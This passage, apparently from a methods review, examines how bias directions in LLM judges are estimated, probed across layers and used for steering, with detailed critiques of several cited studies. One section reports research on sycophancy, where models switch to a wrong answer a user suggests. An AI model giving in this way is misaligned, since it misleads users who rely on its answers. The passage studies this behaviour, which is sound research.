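Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain how these estimators are related. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression and the linear discriminant give the same direction with unlimited data. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and the groups can be perfectly separated, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin as the penalty on its weights goes to zero, which is the kind of boundary a support vector machine is fitted to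 find.

They also connect the discriminant to the mean difference by adding a constant λ to every variance:

v_λ ∝ (S_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

where I is the identity matrix. This solves the problem of the missing inverse. As λ grows, the original variances matter less and the vector turns towards the mean difference. In the example, λ = 2.5, the average of the two variances, gives (0.15, 0.29) and raises the cosine with the mean difference from 0.86 to 0.96.

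Sadeghi and Becker then tested which vectors in this family best detected truthfulness and sentiment, and which best steered them. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both concepts in all three models, the best vector for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best vector for detection did. For sentiment, a vector partway along the family produced an effect 27–56% larger than the mean difference did, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they fitted and steered on the same kind of text. So classification accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a judge's bias direction.

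### How closely the six vectors agree

The table gives the cosines that Xu and colleagues report for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the unfavourable versions of three cues: reviewers, citations and revision.

| | Geometric median | Principal component | Linear discriminant | Logistic classifier | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
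| Geometric median | | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Principal component | | | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Linear discriminant | | | | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Logistic classifier | | | | | 0.94 |

The three summaries of the differences have pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.93, and the three boundary vectors have similarities of at least 0.91. Similarities between the two families are lower, from 0.55 to 0.65. Xu and colleagues conclude that the families converge on a common axis even though they share no training signal.

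The cosines are far above chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Agreement above chance is expected, because the families share data. The distant cued states that define the boundaries are a subset of the cued states used to compute the differences. The high agreement within each family is even less surprising, since the mean and the geometric median are two averages of the same vectors.

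If the classifier's vector and the mean difference have a cosine of 0.6, pushing a hidden state 10 units along the classifier's vector moves it 6 units along the mean difference and 8 units at right angles to it. Pushing along the classifier's vector could therefore affect the judge quite differently from pushing along the mean difference.

The families differ partly because of the adjustment for covariance. The cosine between δ and S_W⁻¹δ can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. This minimum is 0.8 for κ = 4 and falls below 0.58 once κ reaches about 10. Variances in real hidden states can easily differ by more than a factor of 10, so the adjustment could account for the whole gap.

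The two families also use different comparisons. Each Δ_i compares an input with its own clean partner, which cancels much of the question's content. The boundary estimators compare clean states from all questions with cued states from only some of them. The note about disapproving reviewers lowered scores most on everyday reasoning, so those questions are probably overrepresented among the cued states that pass the threshold. A classifier can then improve its accuracy by detecting the subject of the question. Fitting the boundaries to clean and cued versions of the same questions would test this. If the cosines with the mean difference rose, the mismatch in questions would be part of the explanation.

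For the steering experiments, Xu and colleagues keep the geometric median, the principal component and the logistic classifier.

### How much separation the selection creates

Selecting distant states makes the groups easier to separate. Suppose the projections of clean states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a cue shifts them by only 0.5. Without selection, the best threshold, 0.25, classifies 60% of clean and cued states correctly.

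If we keep only the cued states that are further from 0 than 90% of the clean ones (above 1.645 or below -1.645), about 14% of the cued states remain, and 89% of those are on the positive side. A threshold of 1.645 sorts 89% of them correctly, along with 95% of the clean states. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 92%, although the effect of the cue is the same. In this example, the selection exaggerates a real difference. It would not create one if the cue had no effect, because the remaining states would then be split evenly between the two sides.

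A flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any two groups of hidden states, even with random labels, if the total number of states is no larger than the number of dimensions plus one. With 4,096 dimensions, that limit is 4,097 states. High accuracy on a training set within this limit is therefore not evidence of a real difference between the groups, and only accuracy on new inputs can show whether there is one.

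The distance cut may also select the wrong inputs, because it measures how far a cued state lies from the centre of the clean states rather than from its own clean partner. If an unusual question has a clean state far from the centre, its cued state will probably pass the cut even if the cue barely moved it. The boundary could then partly reflect what makes some questions unusual.

Even so, the selection can't be the main reason clean and cued inputs are separable. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier on features of the hidden states to distinguish clean inputs from all unfavourably cued ones, whether or not the score had changed. Its AUROC on test questions was 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher value than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The groups are easy to tell apart because one of them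 contains the cue. A direction captures everything that consistently differs between the two groups, and better estimators can't solve this more basic problem.

### What the two groups have in common

In Xu and colleagues' data, the cued inputs contain a note and the others don't, so the fitted vector can represent the note's presence, its meaning, its effect on the score, or a mixture of these. Requiring a two-point shift doesn't remove presence or meaning, because all the selected cued inputs still contain the note. Comparing approving notes with disapproving ones would remove presence, since both groups would have a note of the same form.

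Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, kept the cue in both groups. They gave multiple-choice questions to five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some prompts included a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that they believe the answer is C. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. An input counts as "flipped" if the cue made the model switch to the suggested wrong answer, and as "resisted" if the model still answered correctly. The direction is the difference between the two means, scaled to length 1:

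v = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖

They computed this on each of four datasets and averaged the results, so that no dataset dominated. Since the cue is in both groups, the vector can't just reflect its presence. When they fitted the vector on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, it distinguished flipped from resisted inputs with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. This is much lower than the 0.97 for distinguishing clean from cued inputs, but predicting whether a cue will flip a model's output is harder than detecting the cue.

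The design introduces a different confound because the two groups now contain different questions. A model may give in more readily on hard questions, so the vector could represent difficulty. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by removing the cue from the same questions and checking whether a probe could still tell the groups apart. They ran the test on the base models (the versions before instruction tuning), using the tuned models' results as labels. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, the AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it, so difficulty explained little. For five other kinds of cue, the AUROC averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it, so the probe barely separated the groups in the base models even with the cue. The tuned models' figures are higher but were compared only with random directions, so difficulty may still contribute to them.

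This method also needs enough examples of both outcomes. OLMo-2-7B, one of the five models, gave in about 99% of the time when the prompt falsely showed a wrong answer as its own earlier reply. In two of the datasets it never resisted, so there were no resisted examples to compare against. Judges will probably provide enough of both, since many cues in Xu and colleagues' data left the score unchanged. Xu and colleagues set those pairs aside, but the pairs could serve as the resisted group.

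A third kind of contrast uses instructions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. In its first design, the biased prompt contained only a task meant to trigger the bias. The control prompt added an instruction such as "Think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts" before the same task.

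Linear probes separated the two kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy on held-out data, but Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned to detect the added instruction. Accuracy was above 99% even at layer 0, the earliest they measured, where the model has done very little processing. It was also 100% at the best layer for each of 30 judgment biases, although these have little in common. The last token can draw on the whole prompt, so if one group of prompts always contains an extra sentence, a probe can separate the groups without detecting the bias.

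The repaired design gives both prompts an instruction with the same heading, structure and number of tokens. In the prompts about vivid events, both versions explain that such events are easier to recall. One continues, "Such events often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are." The other continues, "Such ease of recall does not reliably reflect true frequency or likelihood." The versions are supposed to differ in whether they encourage or discourage reliance on the mental shortcut.

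Accuracy, averaged over all layers, barely changed for most biases:

| Type of bias | Llama, first design | Llama, repaired | Qwen, first design | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 99.99% | 99.82% | 99.97% | 99.82% |
| Information processing | 99.40% | 98.43% | 99.75% | 97.91% |
| Social | 99.73% | 93.83% | 99.56% | 93.91% |
| Response | 99.91% | 99.59% | 99.94% | 98.80% |

After the repair, the probes can no longer rely on the presence or length of an instruction, which rules out the simplest explanation for their accuracy. Huang and colleagues take the remaining accuracy as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves. But the two instructions still use different words, and a probe can detect those words whether or not they influence the model's answer.

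The repaired probes also fail the test that exposed the flaw in the first design. Their accuracy averages 99.82% over 80 layers, so the errors at all layers add up to only 14.4 percentage points. Even if they all occurred at a single layer, accuracy there would still be above 85%, so the probes must work well in the earliest layers too. As further evidence for the repair, the researchers say that the directions at distant layers became less similar. But they describe the repaired similarities only as below 0.3, which doesn't establish a drop from the first design's averages of 0.18 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen.

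The three studies all call their result a bias direction, but the vectors represent different things:

| Study | First group | Second group | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Cued inputs with a large score shift | Inputs without the cue | Presence and wording of the cue |
| Gupta and colleagues | Cued inputs where the model gave in | Cued inputs where it resisted | Difficulty of the questions |
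| Huang and colleagues | Prompts that encourage a shortcut | Prompts that discourage it | Wording of the instruction |

The best contrast depends on the purpose. If the goal is to undo a reviewer note's effect, it may not matter whether the vector also represents the note's presence, as long as subtracting it restores the score. A claim about why only some notes lower the score needs a contrast in which both groups contain the note, like that of Gupta and colleagues.

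### SteerFair, an early method without labels

All these contrasts require someone to sort the inputs into groups. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents SteerFair, a method developed for models that answer questions about images. It needs no correct answers and no record of when the model was biased. Instead, it relies on some biases following simple rules, such as "always choose the first option".

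To imitate this rule, the researchers take a question that ends "Answer yes or no" and append the answer "yes". They then reverse the options to "Answer no or yes" and append "no". The answer is the first option in both examples, and at least one of the answers must be wrong. In a second set of examples, the answer is always the last option. The researchers record the outputs of the model's attention heads, the parallel units within each attention block, at the last token. For each head, they take the first principal component of the outputs from each set.

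One method uses QR decomposition to turn the components into perpendicular vectors of length 1, then averages them. While the model answers new questions, the method subtracts this average from the outputs of selected heads, then rescales the outputs to their original length.

Adila and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks and measured how much accuracy varied with the order of the options. On questions about relations between objects in images, SteerFair reduced the standard deviation of accuracy for LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.126 to 0.054 and left average accuracy at about 71%. A supervised method with 500 labelled examples reduced it to 0.091. For InstructBLIP, the standard deviation fell from 0.242 to 0.006, but average accuracy was about 50%, so about half of the model's answers were still wrong. On science questions, the supervised method did better than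 SteerFair for a third model, IDEFICS, with a standard deviation of 0.079 using 100 labels, compared with 0.152 for SteerFair.

It is less clear what the vectors represent. Every example in a set follows the same rule, so the rule doesn't contribute to the variation among them. In the first set, half of the examples end in "yes" and half in "no", and the questions also vary. If the software centres the data, the first principal component may represent one of these differences instead of a preference for the first option. Without centring, the component will lie close to the average output of the head. The signs of the components are also arbitrary, and changing them changes the average of the vectors. The intervention reduces sensitivity to order in many of these cases, but this doesn't show that the model has a direction for "choose the first option".

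## Layer sweeps: where a direction can be read and where it can be used

In a judge with 32 layers, researchers can fit a direction at any layer and add it at any layer. They usually choose by sweeping, or repeating a measurement at many layers and comparing the results. Some sweeps measure how well the direction can be read at each layer, such as how well a probe tells cued inputs from clean ones. Others measure how well it can be used, such as how far the scores move when researchers add the vector at that layer. The best layer often differs between the two kinds of sweep.

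### Why each layer needs its own vector

A vector fitted at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B would usually be the wrong one to add at layer 25, because the layers in between change how the hidden states of cued and clean inputs differ. A researcher could still add it, since hidden states are the same size at every layer.

The prompt ends with the same instructions whether or not the answer carries a note. The last token is therefore identical in both inputs, and before the first layer the difference between its two vectors is zero. The difference then builds up as attention blocks copy information from the note and feed-forward blocks transform it:

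Δ_l = Σ (change in attention output + change in feed-forward output), summed over all layers up to l

A layer's contribution is its output on the cued input minus its output on the clean one, and these contributions add up across layers. Suppose three successive layers contribute (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The total difference is (1, 0) after the first layer, (2, 0) after the second and (2, 3) after the third. The third difference has a cosine of only 0.55 with the other two, so a vector fitted after the second layer would miss most of what separates the inputs after the third.

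Real models show the same drift. In the 80-layer models that Huang and colleagues studied, probe vectors from neighbouring layers between 35 and 45 had cosines above 0.7, while vectors from distant layers had cosines below 0.3. Xu and colleagues also found that the differences become more specific to the cue in later layers. Their two-dimensional maps compared the differences produced by the claim of careful revision with those produced by the "known extremist" label. The two groups were weakly separated at layer 5, clearly separated at layer 15 and distinct at layer 25. Such maps distort distances, so this is only rough evidence, but the pattern was the same in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

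### The depth profile of Llama-3.1-8B

Xu and colleagues measured how well they could read the unfavourable cues at six depths. They number the layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

| Layer | Separability along the linear discriminant | AUROC of the classifier | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
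| 20 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The last layer is the best of the six when measured by the discriminant but the worst when measured by the classifier, for which the best layer is 10 or 15. The most separable layer therefore depends on the measure, and a claim about it is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which measure was used.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the classifier does well in the middle layers because it can still exploit the wording of the cue, and that a cleaner bias direction replaces this signal later. That may be right, but the fall from 0.94 to 0.87 could also come from their using the same penalty on large weights, C = 1, at every layer. Hidden states in Llama models grow longer with depth, so a classifier can separate late states with smaller weights. The penalty then has less effect, and the classifier may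 overfit more at layer 31. The discriminant avoids some of this problem because its shrinkage adapts to the data. Choosing C separately for each layer on development data would show which explanation is correct.

The rise in the discriminant's figure is harder to dismiss. The distance cut on cued states inflates separability, but the cut is strictest at layer 5, so it probably inflates separability most in the early layers.

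### The stated rule and the layers in the results

Xu and colleagues say that, for each cue, they steer at the layer where cued and clean inputs are most separable on the development set. They report that this consistently selects layers 15 to 31, but their results don't match this description. The table lists the layers they used to add a bias to clean inputs and to correct it on cued ones.

| Cue | Adding: geometric median | Adding: principal component | Adding: classifier | Correcting: geometric median | Correcting: principal component | Correcting: classifier |
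|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, unfavourable | 7 | 31 | 15 | 22 | 29 | 23 |
| Citations, unfavourable | 31 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| Revision, unfavourable | 7 | 31 | 18 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| Identity, unfavourable | 30 | 31 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Length, unfavourable | 25 | 31 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Revision, favourable | 22 | 31 | 25 | – | – | – |

Two of the 18 settings for adding a bias use layer 7, well outside the stated range. The rule should also give one layer per cue, but no cue has the same layer for all three estimators. Choosing layers from the pooled profile above would give layer 31 by one measure and layers 10 to 15 by the other, not a spread from 15 to 31.

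They most likely steered at many layers and kept the one that worked best, since their appendix describes the settings as the best for each method on the development set. This is a better rule than the stated one because it measures how well steering works at each layer. But it also makes the results easier to misread, because the chosen layer is no longer independent evidence that separability predicts where steering works.

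It is also unclear which layers they tried. Their plots of steering by depth cover layers 1, 4, 7, 12, 15, 18, 25, 30 and 31. The plots omit layers 22 and 28, which appear among the settings for adding a bias, and the layers used in eight of the nine settings for correcting one.

For all six cues, the largest shift came from layer 30 or 31. Across the middle layers, the shift varied little, with W1 (averaged over the three estimators) between 0.4 and 0.7 points. At layer 31, it rose sharply for the strongest cues, reaching 1.75 for the reviewer note. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is spread over many layers and that no single layer is critical.

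However, the estimators behind these averages differ widely. At layer 15, the classifier's vector for the reviewer note shifted scores by 1.74 points. If the average there was at most 0.7, the three shifts add up to at most 2.1, which leaves no more than 0.36 points for the other two vectors combined. At layer 31, the principal component produced a shift of 3.43, and the same calculation leaves an average of 0.91 for the other two. Both calculations assume that the plots and the separate results come from the same runs. The best layer therefore depends on the estimator too, even though the average curve is flat.

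### Reading and steering in other models

The best layers for reading a direction and the layers chosen for steering seem to differ most in the work of Huang and colleagues. With their repaired prompts, probes were most accurate at layer 40 of 80 in four of the eight combinations of model and type of bias, at layer 79 in two, and at layers 2 and 28 in one each. Their final settings steer at much earlier layers, 10 and 15 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0 and 10 for Qwen2.5-72B.

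Neither half of this contrast is very certain. Except for social biases, accuracy was close to perfect at most layers, so layer 40 can hardly have been much better than most others. The smallest dataset had 214 pairs, and a fifth of them (about 43 pairs, or 86 prompts) were for testing, so a single mistake lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Several layers probably tied at or near 100%.

To test steering, Huang and colleagues first swept every tenth layer from 0 to 70, with whole-number strengths from −10 to 10. They then searched more finely, using only layers 5, 10 and 15 for Llama and layers 0, 5 and 10 for Qwen. Their account of the first sweep is inconsistent, because they place the strongest effects around layer 40 in both models but in the next sentence name layer 10 for Llama and layer 0 for Qwen. The best settings they list support the second account.

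A more serious problem is that the first sweep may have found the layers where intervening most easily disrupts the model. The settings that eliminated the bias used strengths of 3 to 8, but Huang and colleagues report that accuracy on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, had already fallen to zero at a strength of 1. A broken model also stops giving biased answers. Random vectors later reduced the bias about as much as the fitted ones, which is consistent with disruption.

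Using the same range of strengths at every layer also favours early layers, because a push of fixed length is larger relative to the shorter hidden states there. We can't tell from these experiments whether a properly scaled push at layer 40 would have worked better.

Gupta and colleagues show more clearly where a direction can be read. At each layer, they tested how well their vector separated flipped inputs from resisted ones on a dataset left out of the fitting. In all five instruction-tuned models, separation was best between 55% and 74% of the way through the network. The peak was at layer 17 for Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.82, and at layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.85.

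This fits the profile from Xu and colleagues, although the two sets of tasks differ. Their classifier only has to detect an unfavourable cue, and it already reaches 0.89 at layer 5. Whether the model will give in to the cue becomes readable later in the network, presumably because the model first has to combine the cue with the question. A researcher who wants to predict whether a note will change the score should therefore look at later layers than one who only wants to detect the note.

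*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a single layer for both reading and steering. In six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell whether the model was about to choose a stereotyped answer or a neutral one. Validation accuracy peaked in the middle layers and was still above 87% at the last layer in every model. The classifier at the chosen layer checks each new input. If it detects bias, the method adds the mean difference between the hidden states for neutral and stereotyped answers, without rescaling it. Otherwise, the method leaves the hidden state unchanged.

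The chosen layer was between 13 and 15 in all six models. Li and colleagues describe it as the layer with the highest accuracy on 2,200 questions from BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. This could mean the accuracy of the classifier or the accuracy of the model's answers after steering at that layer. They add that the classifier "also" peaks in the middle layers, which hints at the second meaning. If they used the classifier's accuracy, they assumed that the best layer for reading is good for steering, which using the answers would have tested.

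Steering at this layer raised Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ from 71% to 90%. The classifier's training data, the steering vector and the choice of layer also came from BBQ, so UNQOVER, a separate set of questions about stereotypes, is a better test. Accuracy on UNQOVER rose from 21% to 58%. A middle layer can therefore work for both reading the direction and steering with it, though these results don't show that it is the best layer for either.

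### Steering every layer at once

Gupta and colleagues steer at every layer instead of choosing one. They subtract a vector from the last token's hidden state, using each layer's own part of the direction. A practical advantage is that each layer processes a state that has already been corrected.

The pushes also accumulate, because whatever the method subtracts at layer 5 is still missing from the sum at layer 6. Suppose it applies a push of length 1 at each of 32 layers, and the layers only pass the pushes along. The total push has length 32 if all the vectors point the same way, and √32, or about 5.7, if they are all at right angles to each other. With real vectors, the total is somewhere in between, and the layers also respond to the pushes. A strength that is safe at one layer may therefore be far too high at all of them together.

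Each vector also comes from runs without steering. By layer 20, the earlier pushes may already have removed much of the bias, and subtracting the full vector again can overcorrect. A researcher could instead fit the vectors in order, each on hidden states that the earlier pushes have already changed, but that requires recording hidden states again for every layer.

For reading, using all the layers together was worse than using the best one. Joining the hidden states from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B gives a vector of 131,072 numbers, and projecting it onto the direction gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for layer 17 alone. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 0.82 and 0.85. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the early layers add noise. The joined projection sums over the layers and gives more weight to those with a large average difference, even if that difference is unreliable. The comparison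 slightly favours the single layer, because Gupta and colleagues picked the best of 32 after seeing the results.

They steered only at all layers together. The results show that the whole set of vectors affects the answer, but a handful of layers could be responsible for most of that effect. The experiments therefore don't show whether layer 17 would also be the best single layer to steer, or where the model turns a cue into a wrong answer.

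### Steering after the last layer

After layer 31, only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain, so we can calculate the effect of steering exactly. Let h be the last token's hidden state and r the root mean square of its entries. For each token t, let w_t be its row in the unembedding matrix, with every entry multiplied by the normalisation's learned weight. The logit is

z_t = (w_t · h) / r

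(This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) After we add αv, it becomes

z′_t = (w_t · h + α w_t · v) / r′

where r′ is the root mean square of h + αv. The vector adds α(w_t · v)/r′ to each token's logit. Since r′ is the same for every token, it has no influence on which logit is largest.

Take r = 2 and α = 20, and suppose w_t · v is 0.03 for the token "5", 0.01 for "6" and −0.02 for "7". If v is at right angles to h, r′ is about 2.02, close enough to 2 to ignore the difference. The three logits then change by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2:

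| | "5" | "6" | "7" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, before | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Answer A, after | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Answer B, before | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Answer B, after | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 6 |

Both answers get the same push towards "5", whatever they contain. Answer A's score drops from 6 to 5 because "6" was barely ahead. For answer B, "6" leads "5" by 1.6, and each unit of α reduces that lead by 0.01, so its score stays at 6 until α passes 160.

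Building a vector that works this way requires no biased input. The vector w_4 − w_6, scaled to length 1, raises "4" relative to "6" for any input. It would lower many scores but contain no information about reviewers, citations or extremists.

The two-point threshold for choosing pairs pushes the fitted vector towards exactly this kind of direction, and after the last layer we can prove it. Suppose a cue lowers a score from 6 to 4. The judge chose "6" for the clean input, so w_6 · h_clean > w_4 · h_clean. It chose "4" for the cued input, so w_4 · h_cued > w_6 · h_cued. Adding the two inequalities gives

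(w_4 − w_6) · (h_cued − h_clean) > 0

So at layer 31, the difference between the states must favour "4" over "6", and so must the mean difference over all pairs with this drop. This would be true even if a spelling mistake or a change of font had caused the drop. The proof doesn't cover a mixture of different drops, or the other estimators, but a vector fitted to pairs that all lost at least two points will very probably point towards lower scores. We therefore learn little about how the judge processes the note when adding the vector lowers scores.

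Success at layer 15 is more informative because 16 layers still have to run. The selection doesn't guarantee that a difference at this depth points towards lower digits, so the vector can work only if later layers carry it to the output or respond to it. Part of the effect may still be direct, because the added vector stays in the residual stream. A researcher can estimate this part as α(w_t · v)/r′, using the final r′ of the steered run, and compare it with the measured change in the logits. If the measured change is much larger or has a different pattern, the later layers produced most of the effect.

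This also suggests why adding a bias and correcting one work best at different layers. Xu and colleagues explain that a correction has to come before the late layers determine the score. Another possible reason is that they judged the two tasks differently. For adding a bias, they looked for the largest shift, and layer 31 offers direct control of the digits. For correcting one, they looked for the closest match to the original distribution of scores. A push that shifts every score equally is poorly suited to restoring that distribution if some answers lost two points and others five. When the push is applied at layers 20 to 29, its effect can still vary between answers as it passes through the remaining layers.

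### Choosing a layer

The safest approach is to choose the layer by its effect on scores and use probes only as a check. A researcher could fit a vector on the training questions at each of about ten layers spread evenly through the network. The last two layers belong in the sweep, but their results are better reported separately because a large shift is easy to produce there.

The required strength grows with depth, so the researcher needs to tune it separately at each layer, under the same limits on invalid outputs and lost rank order. The researcher then compares the layers' score shifts on development questions, checking each against the shift from a random vector of the same length at the same layer. If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, the earliest is a sensible choice because more of the judge's processing follows it. A layer that does much better than both its neighbours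 is more likely to be a fluke.

The final measurement of the chosen layer's effect has to use new questions. If all 32 layers have a true effect of 1.0 point and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best layer will appear to have an effect of about 1.2 points, only because the researcher picked the highest of 32 noisy numbers. Publishing the results for every layer also helps, because readers can see whether the chosen layer was one of many good ones.

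Reading a direction at every layer takes little compute, because one run of the model on an input yields the hidden states of all its layers. For 200 pairs, that means 400 runs. Steering needs a new run for each layer, strength and answer, so testing a single vector at 10 layers and 15 strengths on 200 answers takes 30,000 runs. Xu and colleagues put their search at roughly 100 forward passes for each combination of layer, vector and cue. With three vectors and six cues, the nine layers in their plots would take about 16,200 passes, and all 32 layers would take about 57,600. Each pass presumably covers many answers, because a rank correlation can't be computed from one.

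Steering only the last token greatly reduces the compute needed for a sweep. No token attends to a later one, so the earlier tokens' hidden states stay the same at every strength. A program can store what it computed for them once, then rerun only the last token through the layers above the steered one. For a prompt of several hundred tokens, this removes nearly all the compute needed for an extra trial and makes a full sweep practical even for a large judge.

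## Strength sweeps: how far to push along the direction

Researchers steer at many values of α and pick one using a rule suited to their goal. To show that a direction can cause a bias, they can look for the largest shift that leaves the judge working. To undo a bias, they need the strength that returns the scores to their clean values, and pushing further makes the scores worse again.

### The largest shift within two limits

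Xu and colleagues choose the strength that moves the scores furthest without breaking the judge:

α* = the α that maximises W1(steered scores, original scores), subject to V(α) ≥ 0.93 and ρ(α) ≥ ρ_text

V(α) is the validity at strength α, the share of outputs that contain a readable whole number from 1 to 10. ρ(α) is the rank preservation at that strength, and ρ_text is the rank preservation of the written cue. Steering may therefore disturb the order of the answers no more than the written cue does.

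Without the rank limit, the rule would favour a useless judge that scored every answer 1. Clean answers in the test set average 5.71, so this judge would have a W1 of 4.71 and perfect validity. No setting in the study moved the scores that far. The rank limit excludes such a judge because identical scores don't rank the answers.

Even without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gives no readable score for 2.6% of inputs, for example because it writes "7–8". Some steered settings still reach 100% validity, so Xu and colleagues presumably measured validity only on inputs that the unsteered judge could score.

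The rank limit differs between cues. When a cue badly disrupts the ranking, the limit allows steering to disrupt it badly too. On the test set, ρ_text is 0.51 for the note about disapproving reviewers, 0.61 for the "known extremist" label, 0.70 for missing citations, 0.72 for shortened text, 0.76 for the note about unreviewed AI output and 0.81 for the claim of careful revision.

The rule also finds the largest tolerable shift, not the size of the bias. The best setting for the reviewer note moved scores by 3.43 points, while the note itself moved them by 1.66. For the six cues, the best setting moved scores 1.8 to 2.4 times as far as the written cue did. To imitate a cue, a researcher would instead pick the α that moves scores as far as the cue does.

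### Searching for the limit

Testing every strength from −100 to 100 in steps of 0.01 would take about 20,000 trials for each combination of cue, layer and vector. Xu and colleagues avoid this because, in their results, W1 usually rises as α grows, while validity and rank preservation fall. On Llama-3.1-8B, W1 followed this pattern in 97% of combinations, validity in 99% and rank preservation in 93%. Where this pattern holds, the best strength is the largest one within the limits, so the search only has to find where a limit is first broken.

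Suppose both limits hold up to α = 23.9. The search starts at 1 and doubles the strength until a limit fails. The values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pass, and 32 fails. The search then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the highest passing value and the lowest failing one. 24 fails, then 20, 22, 23, 23.5, 23.75 and 23.875 pass, and 23.9375 fails. The remaining gap of 0.0625 is below the tolerance of 0.1, so the search stops after 14 trials and returns 23.875.

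The last stage uses simulated annealing to check whether a slightly lower strength works better. This is possible because scores are whole numbers, so W1 can stay flat over a range of strengths or even dip. The search draws random strengths from the 5 units below the limit, here from 18.875 to 23.875. A strength with a higher W1 always replaces the current one. A strength with a lower W1 replaces it with probability

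exp(−(loss of W1) / T)

where T, the temperature, starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% after every trial until it reaches 0.001. A loss of 0.1 points has a 90% chance of acceptance when T is 1 and a 14% chance when T is 0.05. This stage takes 135 trials.

Accepting worse values normally helps an annealing search leave a local peak, because each trial starts near the previous one. Here every trial draws from the same range regardless of the current value, so the search can't get stuck on a local peak. Testing 51 strengths spaced 0.1 apart and keeping the best would cover the range in fewer than half as many trials.

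The fixed width of 5 units also causes a problem at small strengths. If the limit is 2.2, the range extends down to −2.8, where the push moves scores in the opposite direction. Since W1 has no sign, the search would count that movement as a success. The smallest strength in the study is 2.19, so this could happen, but restricting the range to positive values would prevent it.

The search takes roughly 100 "forward passes" per combination, each of which must cover a whole set of answers. Xu and colleagues cap it at 200 passes and describe this as about two orders of magnitude less computation than the full grid. This is consistent with each pass testing one strength on the whole set, since the grid's 20,000 strengths are 100 times the cap.

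For a limit near 76, the doubling takes 8 trials, the halving 10 and the annealing 135, for a total of 153. The development set has 450 questions (15% of those in six benchmarks). If each trial uses all of them, one combination of vector, cue and layer needs almost 69,000 runs of the judge. The 16,200 passes estimated earlier for three vectors, six cues and nine layers would take about 7.3 million runs.

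With 450 answers, a validity of 93% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the data can't locate the true limit to within 0.1, even though the search can find where this sample crosses it.

### Which limit stops the push

Xu and colleagues say in their main text that the strongest pushes are limited by validity, meaning whether the judge still gives readable scores, but they say in an appendix that the rank order breaks down before that point.

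Their test results suggest that each answer is right for some settings. In 7 of the 18 settings for adding a bias, validity was 100%, so it can't have limited the strength. In three others, all at layer 30 or 31, validity was between 93.8% and 94.8%, close enough to 93% that sampling error in the development data could explain the difference.

The note about unreviewed AI output shows the clearest sign of a rank limit. All three vectors stopped at a correlation between 0.800 and 0.805 with 100% validity. The written cue's correlation on the test questions was 0.757, so the limit was probably a little higher on the development questions.

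Neither limit explains why the geometric median's setting for the reviewer note was no stronger than α = 5 at layer 7. Validity there was 99.3%, and the rank correlation was 0.71, far above the limit of 0.51. If W1 keeps rising with α, a larger α should have done better. The search may have stopped early because a limit failed at one isolated strength, leaving larger values untested.

Two settings of the principal component fell below the rank limit on the test questions. The correlation was 0.701 against a limit of 0.723 for shortened text, and 0.788 against 0.812 for the claim of careful revision. This is predictable when choosing the largest strength that passes, because a setting that barely meets a limit on one sample will often miss it on another. A safety margin would help, such as requiring 95% validity on the development set when the aim is 93% on new questions.

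### Strength and the length of the hidden state

The table lists the strengths for Llama-3.1-8B, with the layer in brackets.

| Cue | Adding: geometric median | Adding: principal component | Adding: classifier | Correcting: geometric median | Correcting: principal component | Correcting: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, unfavourable | 5.00 (7) | 75.75 (31) | 5.70 (15) | 9.6 (22) | 48.2 (29) | 12.4 (23) |
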